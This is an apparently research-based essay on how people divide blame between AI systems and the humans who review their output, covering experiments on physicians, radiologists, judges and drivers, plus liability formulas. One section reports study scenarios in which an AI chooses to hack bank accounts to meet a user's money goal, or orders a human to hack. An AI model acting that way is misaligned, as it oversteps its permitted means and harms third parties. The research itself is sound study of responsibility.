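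A bigger concern is that Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished, because they failed questions that checked whether they had understood the story. Random assignment should have put about 515 people in each group, but the exclusions left 401 in the group that read about a physician accepting standard advice and only 284 in the group that read about one rejecting nonstandard advice. Some versions were evidently harder to follow than others, so the people left in each group may not be comparable. But the pattern was the same when they included everyone.

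By 2023, the four ratings from US adults were still in the same order, which Tacconelli and colleagues count as a successful replication, but the differences were much smaller. The AI's backing now raised ratings by 0.42 points and the standard dose raised them by 0.29, while the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Tobia and colleagues had expected any legal incentive to accept AI advice to grow as its use became more common. The later figures suggest that it shrank, but the question's wording had also changed, so they may not reflect a change in attitudes.

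With nonstandard advice, US adults in 2023 rated acceptance 5.16 and rejection 5.03. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment can miss a real difference, so Tacconelli and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. In such a test, researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out one that large in either direction. This study used half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points, and the data ruled out a difference that large.

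That threshold was generous, since even the 0.71-point penalty for rejecting standard advice falls below it. The range of differences that fit the data is more useful. It ran from 0.10 points in favour of rejection to 0.36 in favour of acceptance. Among German physicians, it ran from 0.12 in favour of rejection to 0.67 in favour of acceptance, so their result only just passed the test, and they may really prefer acceptance.

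Tacconelli and colleagues included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts, whereas in the US a lay jury usually decides. The physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they rated accepted advice nearly the same whether or not the dose was standard. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that physicians, too, favor both following the AI and giving the standard dose. But the study found no statistically significant sign that giving the standard dose improved the physicians' ratings, so a preference for following the AI alone describes them about as well. Only 248 physicians remained after exclusions, all recruited through four university hospitals, and they may have had less specialist knowledge and courtroom experience than court-appointed experts.

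German laypeople tended to favour standard care, and whether the care was standard affected their ratings more than whether the AI supported it. They rated rejecting nonstandard advice slightly higher than accepting it, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Almost all of these averages are above 4, the middle of the scale. Participants mostly found even the less popular decisions fairly reasonable, and it isn't clear how many verdicts a shift of half a point would change.

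### A missed brain bleed

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to decide whether a radiologist was liable for a missed diagnosis. In one story, a radiologist fails to see bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. In another, a radiologist misses a cancer in a patient's chest, and the patient dies after a delay in treatment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the experiment.

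A radiologist misses the same abnormality in every version of a story, and only the details about the AI change. One version has no AI. In the others, the AI either finds the abnormality or misses it too, and some participants also learn how often the AI makes mistakes.

In the brain-bleed story, participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for overriding a correct AI alert than for approving a wrong all-clear. When the AI had found the bleed, 72.9% sided with the plaintiff (the party suing the radiologist), compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too.

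In the version without AI, about 56% sided with the plaintiff. That share was about 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist contradicted a correct AI, but only 6 points lower when the radiologist agreed with a mistaken one. With at most about 270 people in each group, chance could easily produce a 6-point difference. Tobia and colleagues could show that accepting AI advice was better for a physician than rejecting it, but they had no version without AI, so they could not show whether the physician would have fared better without it.

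In the version where the AI had also missed the bleed, the proportion siding with the plaintiff fell from half to a third when participants also learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its all-clears that are wrong. Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people who knew the error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI.

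Bernstein explains this by saying that people tend to think of AI as magic until they see its error rates. This makes sense for a radiologist who contradicted the AI, because an alert is less damning if alerts are often wrong. It fits less well for a radiologist who agreed with the AI, because learning that the AI is fallible should make its agreement a worse excuse. Perhaps participants took a low error rate to mean that the AI's all-clears are usually safe to rely on, or that this bleed was unusually hard to see. In either case, a radiologist's lawyer would have good reason to show a jury the error rates.

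In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, Bernstein and colleagues used the brain-bleed case again to test whether it matters how the radiologist works with the AI. As AJMC (2026) describes the case, a 50-year-old patient comes to the emergency department with signs of a stroke, and the doctor orders a scan before giving t-PA, a drug that could make a bleed worse. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, the radiologist finds no bleed, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

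Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the second, the radiologist looked at the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. According to Penn State, nearly 75% thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who looked twice.

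The difference is large, given that both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion and the second had missed the bleed twice. Participants may have given the second radiologist credit for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. That radiologist did both, so the experiment can't show which mattered, and Bernstein and colleagues didn't explore participants' reasons. A version in which the radiologist looks twice after the alert would help separate the two explanations.

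The 53% is also close to the 56% from the earlier experiment's version without AI. Reading the scan twice may therefore remove most of the penalty for contradicting a correct alert, though this compares people from two separate studies. A second reading also takes time, and Bernstein thinks each practice has to decide whether it is worth it. AJMC's news report on the study (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the bleed too.

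Researchers studying older and simpler tools had already found that people judge a doctor differently for following a tool than for defying it, but the researchers disagree about how a doctor without a tool compares. *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006) reports an experiment in which 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about doctors whose decisions had turned out badly. The students found less fault with a doctor who had followed a computerised decision aid, even against the doctor's own opinion. They found a doctor who had defied the aid about as much at fault as one who hadn't used any. In the brain-bleed story, by contrast, disagreement counted against the doctor and agreement helped little, if at all.

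In the most realistic study, researchers sent a DVD of a filmed malpractice trial to 1,000 US adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The physician in the film has to decide whether a patient has appendicitis, in some versions with the help of the Alvarado score, a clinical scoring system. *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006) first reported that the physician was more likely to lose the case after ignoring a score that pointed to appendicitis.

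*The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), the journal article published two years later, reported that using the aid had no influence on the verdict. The verdict depended on whether the physician's decision fitted the patient's symptoms. Both accounts report that, among jurors who had already found against the physician, those who saw a physician defy the aid wanted a harsher penalty.

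### A judge who releases a defendant

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested a story very close to Surden's. In every version, a judge chooses probation over prison for a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others, the judge has advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice is either for probation, which the judge follows, or for prison, which the judge rejects.

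Participants rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10. Ozer and colleagues, like Surden, expected agreeing with the algorithm to reduce the blame and disagreeing to increase it. In two US samples of 923 and 1,842 people, both increased blame slightly compared with a judge who decided alone. Agreement added about 0.8 points (9% of the scale's length) and disagreement about 0.5 points (about 6%). The two effects did not differ significantly.

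Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm, so the effect does not seem to be specific to software.

The effects were small, and Ozer and colleagues tried to reproduce them in a third sample of 1,423 people. This time they compared only a judge who decided alone, one who agreed with the algorithm and one who disagreed with it. Both effects were in the same direction but smaller, and no longer statistically significant. The algorithm probably makes little or no difference to the average amount of blame. In the earlier samples, it also had no effect on whether participants would vote for the judge.

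Behind the average, blame did vary with participants' trust in experts. When the judge went against the algorithm, those with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. When the judge decided alone, trust in experts made almost no difference. People who distrust experts apparently see nothing wrong with ignoring an algorithm. Most of the sample didn't trust experts enough for the judge's disagreement to add any blame, which may be why the penalty Surden expected didn't appear.

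Participants who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and people who said this also assigned more blame. In their comments, participants often stressed the judge's duty to decide, for example by writing that "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about 66% of the effect of agreement on blame, but they warn that the estimate isn't very robust. The effect itself may also have been zero in that sample.

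### Why the results differ

Which mistake people judge more harshly depends on the case. They judge a doctor who rejects standard advice, or a radiologist who dismisses a correct alert, more harshly than one who follows a mistaken AI. When a physician receives nonstandard advice, they judge the two mistakes about equally. When the reviewer is a judge, there is no clear difference. No experiment has varied the features that might explain these results within a single scenario, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

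The most obvious difference is how clearly the AI was right. If an AI system marks a bleed that later proves real, everyone learns that the bleed could have been found in the image, so the radiologist's "no bleed" is hard to defend. If a judge rejects an algorithm's recommendation of prison and the defendant later kills someone while driving drunk, the algorithm looks right too, but the crash hadn't happened when the judge decided. Another defendant with the same record might have stayed sober for years. So a person can accept that the algorithm was right and still think the judge made a reasonable bet.

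The cancer-drug story is less clear-cut than either. The harm shows that the physician's dose was bad for this patient, but she received only one of the two doses, so nobody knows how she would have done on the other. That might help explain why US adults in 2023 penalised the physician only mildly.

Judgments also depend on whether there is an accepted way to act. A physician who rejects nonstandard advice can say that most colleagues would have given the same dose, which roughly cancels the disadvantage of having gone against the AI. In the filmed trial, jurors could similarly judge the decision against the patient's symptoms. The radiologist has a weaker defence, because there is no agreed rule for how faint a bleed must be before a careful reader may miss it. Jurors need other evidence of how hard the bleed was to see, and the AI's result is the only such evidence in the story. If the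 AI also missed the bleed, jurors can infer that it was probably hard to see. The error rates may matter for the same reason, since jurors can use them to decide how much weight to give the AI's result.

The judge's story also differs in what people expect of the job. Choosing a dose is mostly a technical question, and an approved AI system may give a better answer. Choosing between prison and probation also means weighing a defendant's prospects against the safety of strangers. Ozer and colleagues link their results to research in which the public wanted experts to help with how decisions are carried out, not with which decisions to make. On that view, a physician can defer to an algorithm as a good tool, but a judge who does so gives up part of the job.

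This contrast between medicine and the courts shouldn't be overstated, because participants also seemed to want doctors to think for themselves. They were less harsh on the radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. People might also be less harsh on a judge who wrote down a provisional decision before seeing the risk score, but these experiments didn't test this.

The results may differ partly because the questions did. Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to choose between two sides, while Ozer and colleagues asked them how much blame to assign. If many people are nearly undecided, a slight change of opinion can move many of them from one side to the other but barely change an average on a ten-point scale.

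### Reviewers whose decisions do no harm

Tobia and colleagues separate the chance that a decision leads to harm from the chance of liability once harm has occurred. In their experiment, the stories about following or rejecting advice all end in harm, so the opinions it measures are relevant only to the chance of liability, which is one part of a reviewer's legal risk.

The difference can reverse the practical advice. Suppose a physician has good reason to think that the AI's standard advice is wrong for a particular patient. Accepting it carries a 20% chance of harm, and rejecting it a 5% chance. Suppose also that jurors would find the physician liable in 30% of cases where acceptance did harm, and in 60% of cases where rejection did. The overall risk of liability is then 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% for accepting and 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% for rejecting. Jurors are twice as hard on rejection here, but the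 physician who rejects the advice still halves the legal risk, and the patient is much safer. (These figures are invented. The real ones would depend on the patient and on how good the physician's reasons were.)

Holding the outcome constant also makes it impossible to measure outcome bias. Jordan Lowe and Reckers (2006), in *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations*, review research on lawsuits against auditors and describe the effects of knowing the outcome as robust. When participants condemn a radiologist for dismissing a correct alert, some of their disapproval may be for the dismissal and some for the brain damage. To separate these, researchers would need a version in which the radiologist dismisses the same alert and the patient recovers anyway. Pezzo varied the outcome in an experiment with 59 undergraduates, but compared doctors who used a decision aid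 with doctors who didn't, so the experiment can't show how people judge a doctor who wrongly overrides an aid when the patient happens to recover.

Bernstein and colleagues' experiments included only cases in which the radiologist missed something. They did not include a case in which the AI falsely flags a bleed, the radiologist agrees, and the patient is left disabled by a stroke that t-PA might have treated. That radiologist also followed the AI, but jurors might be much less forgiving than they were when both missed a bleed, especially if the radiologist had seen nothing wrong with the scan before the alert.

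The judge in Ozer and colleagues' story likewise errs only by being too lenient. A judge who follows an algorithm's advice and jails a person who would never have driven drunk again has also done harm. That harm would be hard to show to a jury, because someone in prison cannot show that they would have stayed sober.

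## Does the reviewer take blame that belongs to the machine and its makers?

The experiments described so far mostly compared one reviewer with another. But when a pharmacist approves a harmful dose, the developer whose system recommended it and the hospital that gave her ten seconds to check may also be at fault. If she gets most of the blame, they get less than they deserve.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the public tends to blame the nearest operator, who often had little control, while the system keeps its reputation and the people who designed and managed it stay out of view. This can happen without anyone planning it. The term comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human protects the technology by taking the blame. Elish is writing about public perceptions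 of fault, especially in the United States, and not about legal liability.

### The accidents behind the idea

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later came out that managers had ignored recurring faults and cut corners on maintenance, but the story of operator error persisted.

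Her second case is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died. The stall warning added to the confusion because it went silent once the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, then started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. US news reports led with the pilots' mistakes and mentioned the sensors further down.

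Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots contribute to pilots taking the blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a crash follows such a handover, the autopilot has not failed under the rules, so the failure can only be the pilot's.

Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators, and many lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. In the mid-1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. If a technician typed a certain series of commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but indicated that it hadn't, so the technician gave another dose. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had found the software error. The technicians also had no sign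 of trouble except some patients' pain, whereas the nuclear operators and the pilots knew that something was wrong and had at least some power to act.

### What would count as evidence

The operators at Three Mile Island did shut off the pumps, and the pilot did pull the nose up. The headlines show that people blamed them, but not whether people would have blamed them less if a human colleague had done the machine's part. Elish also chose her cases to illustrate the idea, and Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, calls her evidence anecdotal. A better test would keep the human's conduct the same and swap the machine for a person, or take away the human's chance to act and see whether people blame the human less. If people blame each party only for what it did and could have prevented, the general tendency Elish describes does not exist.

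It also matters whether the human gets a larger share of the blame or a larger amount. Suppose two pharmacists each approve a harmful dose, and people rate everyone's blame separately from 0 to 100. The first pharmacist was working with a human colleague who recommended the dose, and each of them gets 60. The second was working with an AI system. She also gets 60, while the system and its makers get 30. Her share is two-thirds instead of half, yet people blame her no more than they blame the first pharmacist. The makers have gained, but she has lost nothing unless somebody divides a compensation bill in proportion. (These figures are invented.)

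Some researchers ask for separate ratings like these. Others ask participants to divide the blame along a single scale, which can only measure shares.

### When both drivers make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested this question in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, using stories about a car with two drivers. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver watches and can intervene. Either driver can be a human or a machine. When a machine steers and a human watches, the human is a reviewer.

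In one set of stories, the primary driver heads towards a pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both have made a mistake. When the secondary driver is human, doing nothing is a wrong approval. Participants rated each driver for blame and for having caused the death, and the researchers combined each driver's two ratings. They also combined ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it, so "the machine" here includes its maker.

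Human drivers scored about 17 points higher than machine drivers in the first study. In the second, the fitted model gives a score of about 70 for a human who failed to correct a machine's mistake and 59.5 for the machine. The gap was wider when the human steered and the machine watched, with about 73 for the human and 48.5 for the machine.

The difference seems to come from a drop in the machine's blame, even though it looks like a moral crumple zone. In the first study, a machine that steered into a pedestrian scored 68.0 when the secondary driver was another machine and 57.2 when it was a human, although both drivers behaved identically in the two stories. In the second study, the machine scored 75.6 when it drove alone. So having a human present reduced the machine's blame. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore underreact to faulty AI in cars, and suggest that national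 safety rules may be needed to compensate.

Participants did not blame the machine less than the human when it alone made a mistake. In another set of stories, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly overrides it, swerving into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver that swerved, and they blamed a machine about as much as a human. The gap in blame between human and machine also did not appear in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

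*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the published version, suggests that the results arise because the public doesn't yet see an AI-controlled car as an agent that can decide freely. The published version had almost 5,000 respondents. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the results.

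*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no human penalty. Its three studies, with 628 participants, covered driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever had violated a norm, whether human or machine. Perhaps people hold a human to a higher standard only when the human and the machine share control of one task. That would make the penalty especially relevant to reviewers, though nobody has compared shared and separate control within one experiment.

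### An error with no obvious culprit

In the car stories, everyone knows what each driver did, but after a real failure it may be unclear who made the mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,801 people and a series of stories about a bank. In the stories, a two-member team handles loan applications. One member is always human, and the other is either an AI system or a second human. An internal investigation finds that the team has made an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay, but the story doesn't reveal which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on sliders from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more responsibility for the member who is always human.

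That human got 7 to 14 points more when paired with an AI system than with another human. (The top of the range is uncertain because the paper gives one average as both 65.59 and 64.59. The lower figure fits the paper's other calculations and would make the largest difference 13 points.) The effect was about the same for a filing error that made another team work some overtime as for falsified financial records.

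When participants judged someone else, they divided responsibility almost evenly between two humans, but gave a human paired with an AI about 65 of 100 points. They were more lenient when they imagined themselves on the team. In the first study, they gave themselves 41 points with a human colleague and 48 with an AI, so they passed less responsibility to the AI but still kept slightly less than half.

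Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister the studies, meaning they didn't publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. This leaves more room for choosing an analysis that happens to give a striking result. The first study's result is fairly weak, but the other three had clearer effects in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

A bail experiment by Avery gave a similar result. Participants read about a judge who set bail at $40,000 on the recommendation of an AI system, although $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped, and auditors later suspected racial bias. 65 people rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the AI), and their average was 37.6. Another 65 read the same story with a human expert in place of the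 AI, and their average was 46.8. Replacing the expert with an AI moved the average about 9 points toward blaming the judge.

Both experiments used scales that divide responsibility between two parties, so the averages show that the human's share grew, but not whether anyone thought worse of the judge or the bank employee. Avery also asked participants to rate the judge and the adviser separately, which could have helped to settle this for the judge, but the article doesn't give those averages.

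Nyilasy and colleagues explain their results by perceived autonomy, the freedom people think each team member has to choose its own actions. An employee can question an AI's answer, depart from it or ask a manager, while the AI works within limits set by other people. People may therefore see the employee as the one who really made the choice. Participants rated the human as having far more autonomy than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the human's responsibility rose. The results didn't support two other explanations. Working with an AI didn't make participants feel their own worth was threatened, and their views on whether the AI had a mind didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

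The evidence that perceived autonomy affects blame is still indirect. Participants rated the AI's autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answers. The researchers also never varied how autonomous the AI was. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) had tried to vary this in *Blaming Humans and Machines* by telling some participants that a hospital's AI had learned to make decisions without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how autonomous participants thought the AI was, so the study couldn't show whether autonomy affects blame.

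If the explanation is right, the extra responsibility isn't necessarily a mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer because neither member is blamed in the story. But an employee in a real bank can usually overrule the software, and not the other way round. Participants who assumed this had a reason to expect more of the employee. The extra responsibility becomes unfair if the employee has the formal power to overrule the software but can't use it in practice.

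### A power to intervene, and no time to use it

In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) studied manual modes, which let a person take control from an AI system. In their first experiment, people preferred to have a manual mode even if the AI was more efficient and the manual mode cost extra. In later experiments, observers blamed a human more for the AI's mistake if a manual mode existed, even when the human had no time or ability to use it, as in a self-driving car crash.

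This is closer than the bank studies to what Elish describes, because the option gives the person no real control. The philosophical accounts require control for blame, so under them the option should make no difference. Arnestad and colleagues examined two possible reasons why it does. People may see the human as more of a cause of the accident, or they may find it easier to imagine what would have happened if the human had taken over. The second tendency is a problem for any reviewer with an override button, because people can always imagine the reviewer pressing it.

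Avery's car experiments give some idea of how much time matters. Three groups of thirty US citizens who could serve on a jury read about 16 accidents in which an AI told a human driver to take over before a crash. One group rated fault from 0 (definitely the human) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault. For the other two groups, the scale named the AI's developers or the company that created it instead of the AI.

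In half the stories, heavy rain blocks the car's sensors, and the crash comes either within about a minute of the handover or at least 15 minutes later. Averaging Avery's results for these stories gives the following scores:

| Party compared with the driver | Crash within about a minute | Crash after 15 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 20 | 9 |
| The AI's developers | 27 | 4 |
| The company | 27 | 8 |

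Potential jurors seem to notice how little time the driver had, but even when the crash came quickly, they put far more of the fault on the driver. Fault scores for the AI, its developers and the company were highest in a story where the AI had driven for hours and the crash came "just moments later", but even there they were only 27, 36 and 33, respectively.

Avery calls this "fumble bias" and considers it unjust, because people perform poorly when a machine suddenly hands them control. But the car stories are weak evidence of injustice. The AI hadn't made an obvious error, since it stopped driving when it could no longer see, and a driver who takes over in a storm can often slow down within a minute. A handover two seconds before impact would be a harder test. The timing effect might also be smaller in court, because each participant could compare quick and slow crashes, while jurors hear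 about only one crash.

In a follow-up to the bail experiment, Avery told half of 80 participants that systems like this set people up to fail, and that it was highly unlikely that any judge could have caught the AI's mistake. Their average was 49, compared with 38 among those who weren't told. This is somewhat encouraging for a lawyer defending a reviewer, but 49 still means that participants held the judge and the AI about equally at fault for an error they had just read was nearly impossible to catch. The story had also described the judge as "ultimately responsible" for the decision, which some participants may have taken as settling the question, whatever the judge could have known.

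### When the machine or its makers get the blame

In other research, people judged machines more harshly than humans. Lima and colleagues cite work by Liu and Du in which people overreacted to crashes caused by autonomous vehicles. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) lists two more autonomous vehicle studies in which people blamed the systems more than the humans.

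These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Awad and colleagues. A person can be angrier about a crash because a machine was driving and still give most of the blame to the human who should have stopped it, since how bad a crash seems is a separate question from how to divide the blame for it.

Carro and Lagnado's own experiments show how much the division depends on who chose to do wrong. In their basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. If the user had ordered the hacking, they blamed the user more. The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants rated the human and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, which gave these averages for blame:

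| What the party did | Human in this role | AI in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for money, without mentioning hacking | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as the way to get it | 94 | 74 |
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the order to hack | 87 | 47 |

Participants gave the human at least 20 points more blame than the AI for the same conduct. The difference was largest for obeying an order. A human who obeys could have refused, and Carro and Lagnado think participants saw the AI as less able to refuse. But an AI that chose a crime on its own still got more blame than the human who had innocently asked for money. People can therefore hold a human to a higher standard and still put most of the blame on the machine.

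None of these people was reviewing an AI's output. The closest to a reviewer was a user in a later experiment, who gave the AI an innocent goal and then left it unsupervised. That experiment also added a developer who had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. They rated the user lower than participants had in the earlier experiment without a developer, but rated the AI about the same. Similarly, the innocent user's blame fell from 50 to 28 when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out.

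Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less. However, the researchers recruited each group separately, so the people in these experiments may have differed from those in the earlier one.

Lima and colleagues found that blame doesn't always shift from one party to another in this way. In three studies with 1,153 people, an AI system either rejected a job applicant or put an emergency patient at the back of the queue. Participants separately rated how much they blamed the AI, its developer and the company or hospital that used it. They blamed the developer and the organisation using the AI heavily. Blame for the developer rose most when the AI gave a discriminatory reason for its decision. Blame for the hospital rose most when the patient died, even though the AI had made the same decision about patients who survived.

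Neither factor made much difference to how much participants blamed the AI, which depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Some wrote that software can't be responsible and gave it almost no blame, while those who wrote that the AI had made the decision blamed it about as much as the humans behind it. (This is partly circular, because participants were explaining a rating they had just given.) The second group also blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did. Participants in general thought the developer and the deployer had more of a duty than the AI to make sure the decision was correct.

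On this evidence, blaming a machine doesn't necessarily shield its makers from blame. But Lima and colleagues' stories have no individual reviewer. Avery's car stories include a driver, and naming the developers or the company instead of the AI shifted little of the fault away from the driver. Avery argues that people look for a single human to hold morally responsible, and that developers are too numerous and too far from the accident.

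Distance can't be the whole explanation, since Carro and Lagnado's developer was just as far away and still got a good deal of the blame. The more important difference may be that this developer had done something wrong that participants could identify. Avery's developers had built a system that had "proven" itself in testing, and nothing in the stories suggested they should have built it differently.

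The Therac-25 fits this explanation too. By the time the public heard of the overdoses, investigators had found a specific software error, and the technicians had no visible mistake to answer for. After a typical wrong approval, everyone can see that the reviewer said yes, but it may take months to establish that the developer skipped a test or that the deployer allowed too little time. Until then, the reviewer's approval may be the only fault anyone can name. When a machine acts against a correct human decision, the human has made no mistake, which may be why Awad and colleagues' participants blamed the machine in full.

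This explains how the reviewer's share can grow, but the total blame depends on who the reviewer is compared with. Arnestad and colleagues compared people who had a manual mode with people who had none, and those who had one were blamed more. So giving an override button to someone who had no say before can bring that person more blame, even if the button is useless.

A radiologist or judge who would otherwise have decided alone, however, may get about as much blame for wrongly approving an AI's output as for making the same mistake without AI, even if the AI's developer gets less than it deserves. In the brain-bleed experiment, jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who had missed the bleed along with the AI than on one who had missed it without AI. Ozer and colleagues found slightly more blame for a judge who had followed an algorithm than for one who had decided alone, but when they repeated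 the study, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

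## When is a reviewer at fault for waiting to verify?

Most reviewers in these experiments either accept an AI's output or reject it, but a real reviewer can also hold it back and check it. Suppose an AI system reads a stroke patient's scan, finds no bleeding, and recommends t-PA, the drug from the brain-bleed case. If the AI has missed a bleed, the drug could kill the patient, and a radiologist who takes fifteen minutes to look again may prevent that. If the AI is right, the check delays the patient's treatment by fifteen minutes.

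In the second case, the radiologist ends up approving a correct output, so all the harm comes from the wait, and a log of final decisions would show no mistake. Whether the radiologist is at fault depends on whether the check was worth the delay, given what was known beforehand.

### When a check is worth the wait

American courts have a well-known formula for this kind of question, which the judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour, a tanker's propeller made a hole in her, and she sank. Her attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon. To decide whether her owner had been careless, Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if

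$$B < P \times L$$

For a reviewer, the precaution is the check, and its burden includes any harm caused by the delay. The right-hand side must also be multiplied by the share of errors that the check would catch.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrong approval causes 100 units of harm, a check catches 75% of errors, and the delay causes 2 units of harm. If 4% of outputs are wrong, a check prevents 0.04 × 0.75 × 100 = 3 units of expected harm, which is more than the delay causes, so the reviewer has a duty to check. If 2% are wrong, a check prevents only 1.5 units, and a reviewer who approves at once isn't negligent. The harm prevented equals the harm from delay at an error rate of about 2.7%. Just below that rate, checking does slightly more harm than good, but the difference is small enough that reasonable reviewers could disagree.

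At the 2% rate, 20 of every 1,000 immediate approvals still end in harm. Checking all 1,000 outputs would have prevented 15 of those harms, saving 1,500, but the delays would have cost 2,000. Each of the 20 approvals will still look careless afterwards, and the patient's lawyer can truthfully say that a check costing 2 would probably have prevented a loss of 100. That argument leaves out the cost of delay for the other 980 patients.

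A reviewer who rightly waits can face the same problem. Suppose one patient in 50 suffers the full harm of 100 because of the delay, for an average harm of 2 per patient. At the 4% error rate, checking 1,000 outputs saves 30 patients from a wrong approval and harms 20 others. Checking prevents more harm than it causes, but the 20 have a grievance, and the AI was right in nearly all their cases.

The reviewer also shouldn't apply the average error rate to every case. Hand pointed out that a barge is more dangerous when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows that a dosing system does badly with kidney patients should assume a well above average chance of error for them. The harm from waiting also varies, from almost none for a routine repeat prescription to very serious for a patient in shock.

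Often the real choice is how long to check, not whether to check at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a check as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error than the last. The best length for the check, in minutes, is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\left(\frac{q}{q^\dagger}\right), \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

- $q$ is the share of outputs that are wrong.
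- $\kappa$ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- $c$ is the cost of an error that gets through, in minutes of work, and $R$ is the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds.
- $q^\dagger$ is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile.

In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 4.3 minutes on each output if 2% are wrong, and about 7.8 minutes if 4% are wrong. In both cases errors remain in about 0.85% of outputs, because further checking isn't worth the time it takes. So even a reviewer who checks for the right amount of time will miss some errors. The model counts only the reviewer's working time. If each minute of waiting also did the patient harm equivalent to a minute of the reviewer's work, the threshold would double to about 1.7%.

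Both formulas need the error rate, which a reviewer rarely knows. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. A pharmacist can't do that between orders, but her hospital can. If the hospital gives her the wrong rate, it shares the responsibility when she checks too little. Lijo tested the effect of a wrong rate on AI reviewers checking figures in short company briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewers checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The test didn't measure how much human reviewers would cut back.

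### How long checking takes

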